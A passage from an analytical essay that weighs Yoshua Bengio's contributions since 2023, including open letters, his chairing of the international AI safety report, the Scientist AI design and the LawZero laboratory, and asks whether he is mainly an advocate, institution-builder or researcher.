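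| Scientist AI | A design, several theorems and small experiments | Peer-reviewed papers and some further theory | Honesty in a year or two; safety at superhuman level perhaps only once such systems exist |
| LawZero | A staff, a board and one experimental paper | Large promises of government money | From 2027, when it plans to show its first products |

Bengio's involvement mattered least to the open letters. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety would have published theirs without him, and Hinton or Russell could have been the first signatory. His signature made the letters harder to dismiss, but so did those of other well-known researchers. The European code is different because somebody had to chair the working group and spend months on the details. Other experts could have done this, and several chaired the other groups.

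The safety report would also have existed without him, because governments had agreed on a shared assessment before it had any findings. But its rules gave the chair unusual power, so the choice of chair mattered more than it would have at the IPCC. Britain needed someone with enough scientific standing to recruit leading researchers, no job at an AI company, and the trust of governments as different as China's and America's. Few people met all three conditions. If a sceptic had chaired it, the report would probably have included more about bias and copyright and less about loss of control.

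Parts of Scientist AI already existed or were being developed elsewhere. Cohen had studied cautious agents, Christiano's group had described the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, and Dalrymple was working on a similar overall plan. Bengio combined these ideas with his group's methods for approximating a posterior, and added the requirement to separate facts from claims in the training data. Someone else might have done this eventually, but two governments seem less likely to have promised up to C$300 million to a less famous scientist who had no working system. LawZero therefore depends more on Bengio's reputation than his other output since 2023 does, and it has the least evidence of success so far.

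### Advocate, institution-builder or researcher

Bengio's public image is that of an advocate, which described him well in 2023 but fits him less well now. The newsletter Obsolete introduced its interview with him from that autumn, *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, by comparing him to the Manhattan Project physicists who later opposed the hydrogen bomb. That year he put his name to three policy papers and no technical safety preprints, and five of the six blog posts in the sample were arguments about risk or policy. From 2024 to October 2025 he wrote nine technical safety papers and seven policy and position papers. The letters and speeches continued, but unlike most campaigners, he was also running a laboratory and chairing an assessment.

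The best evidence that Bengio set out to build institutions comes from the same interview, in which he told Obsolete that the world needed three international bodies. The first would resemble the IPCC and summarise research for governments, which he said would be fairly cheap. The second would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency and coordinate national rules. Countries that accepted a minimum safety standard would trade freely with one another and put up barriers against those that didn't, giving outsiders a reason to join. The third would resemble CERN, the physics laboratory run jointly by many European countries, and would research how to make AI safe and how to test whether a system is dangerous. In a September 2023 blog post, he had also proposed a network of public-interest AI laboratories in several countries, in case regulation failed to stop every misuse.

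Three years later, two bodies of the first kind exist, and Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. LawZero is a small version of the research laboratory, backed by two governments instead of dozens. The coordinating agency does not exist, and in October 2026 he was still signing letters asking for something like it. Others helped create these bodies, but he took a leading role in each.

LawZero exists to build Scientist AI, but Bengio's other institutional work doesn't mainly serve his technical programme. The safety report and the UN panel cover the whole subject and may not recommend his design or any other, and the European code doesn't require anything like Scientist AI.

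Bengio's account of the problem explains why he does both technical and political work. He told Obsolete that a safe method wouldn't be enough, because a safe AI might be slower and more expensive, and somebody could decide not to use it. He called this the social or political problem, rather than the technical one, and thought there was even less time to solve it. On that view, LawZero works on the technical problem, while the campaigns and assessments work on the political one.

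Since 2024, Bengio has been more an institution-builder than a researcher or advocate. Other people could less easily have built his institutions than done his other work, and building them probably took him away from the papers he used to supervise. That balance could change if LawZero's demonstrations go well, because a working Scientist AI would matter more than any committee. The 2026 sample already has six technical safety papers and three policy and position papers, though with so few papers the difference may be chance.
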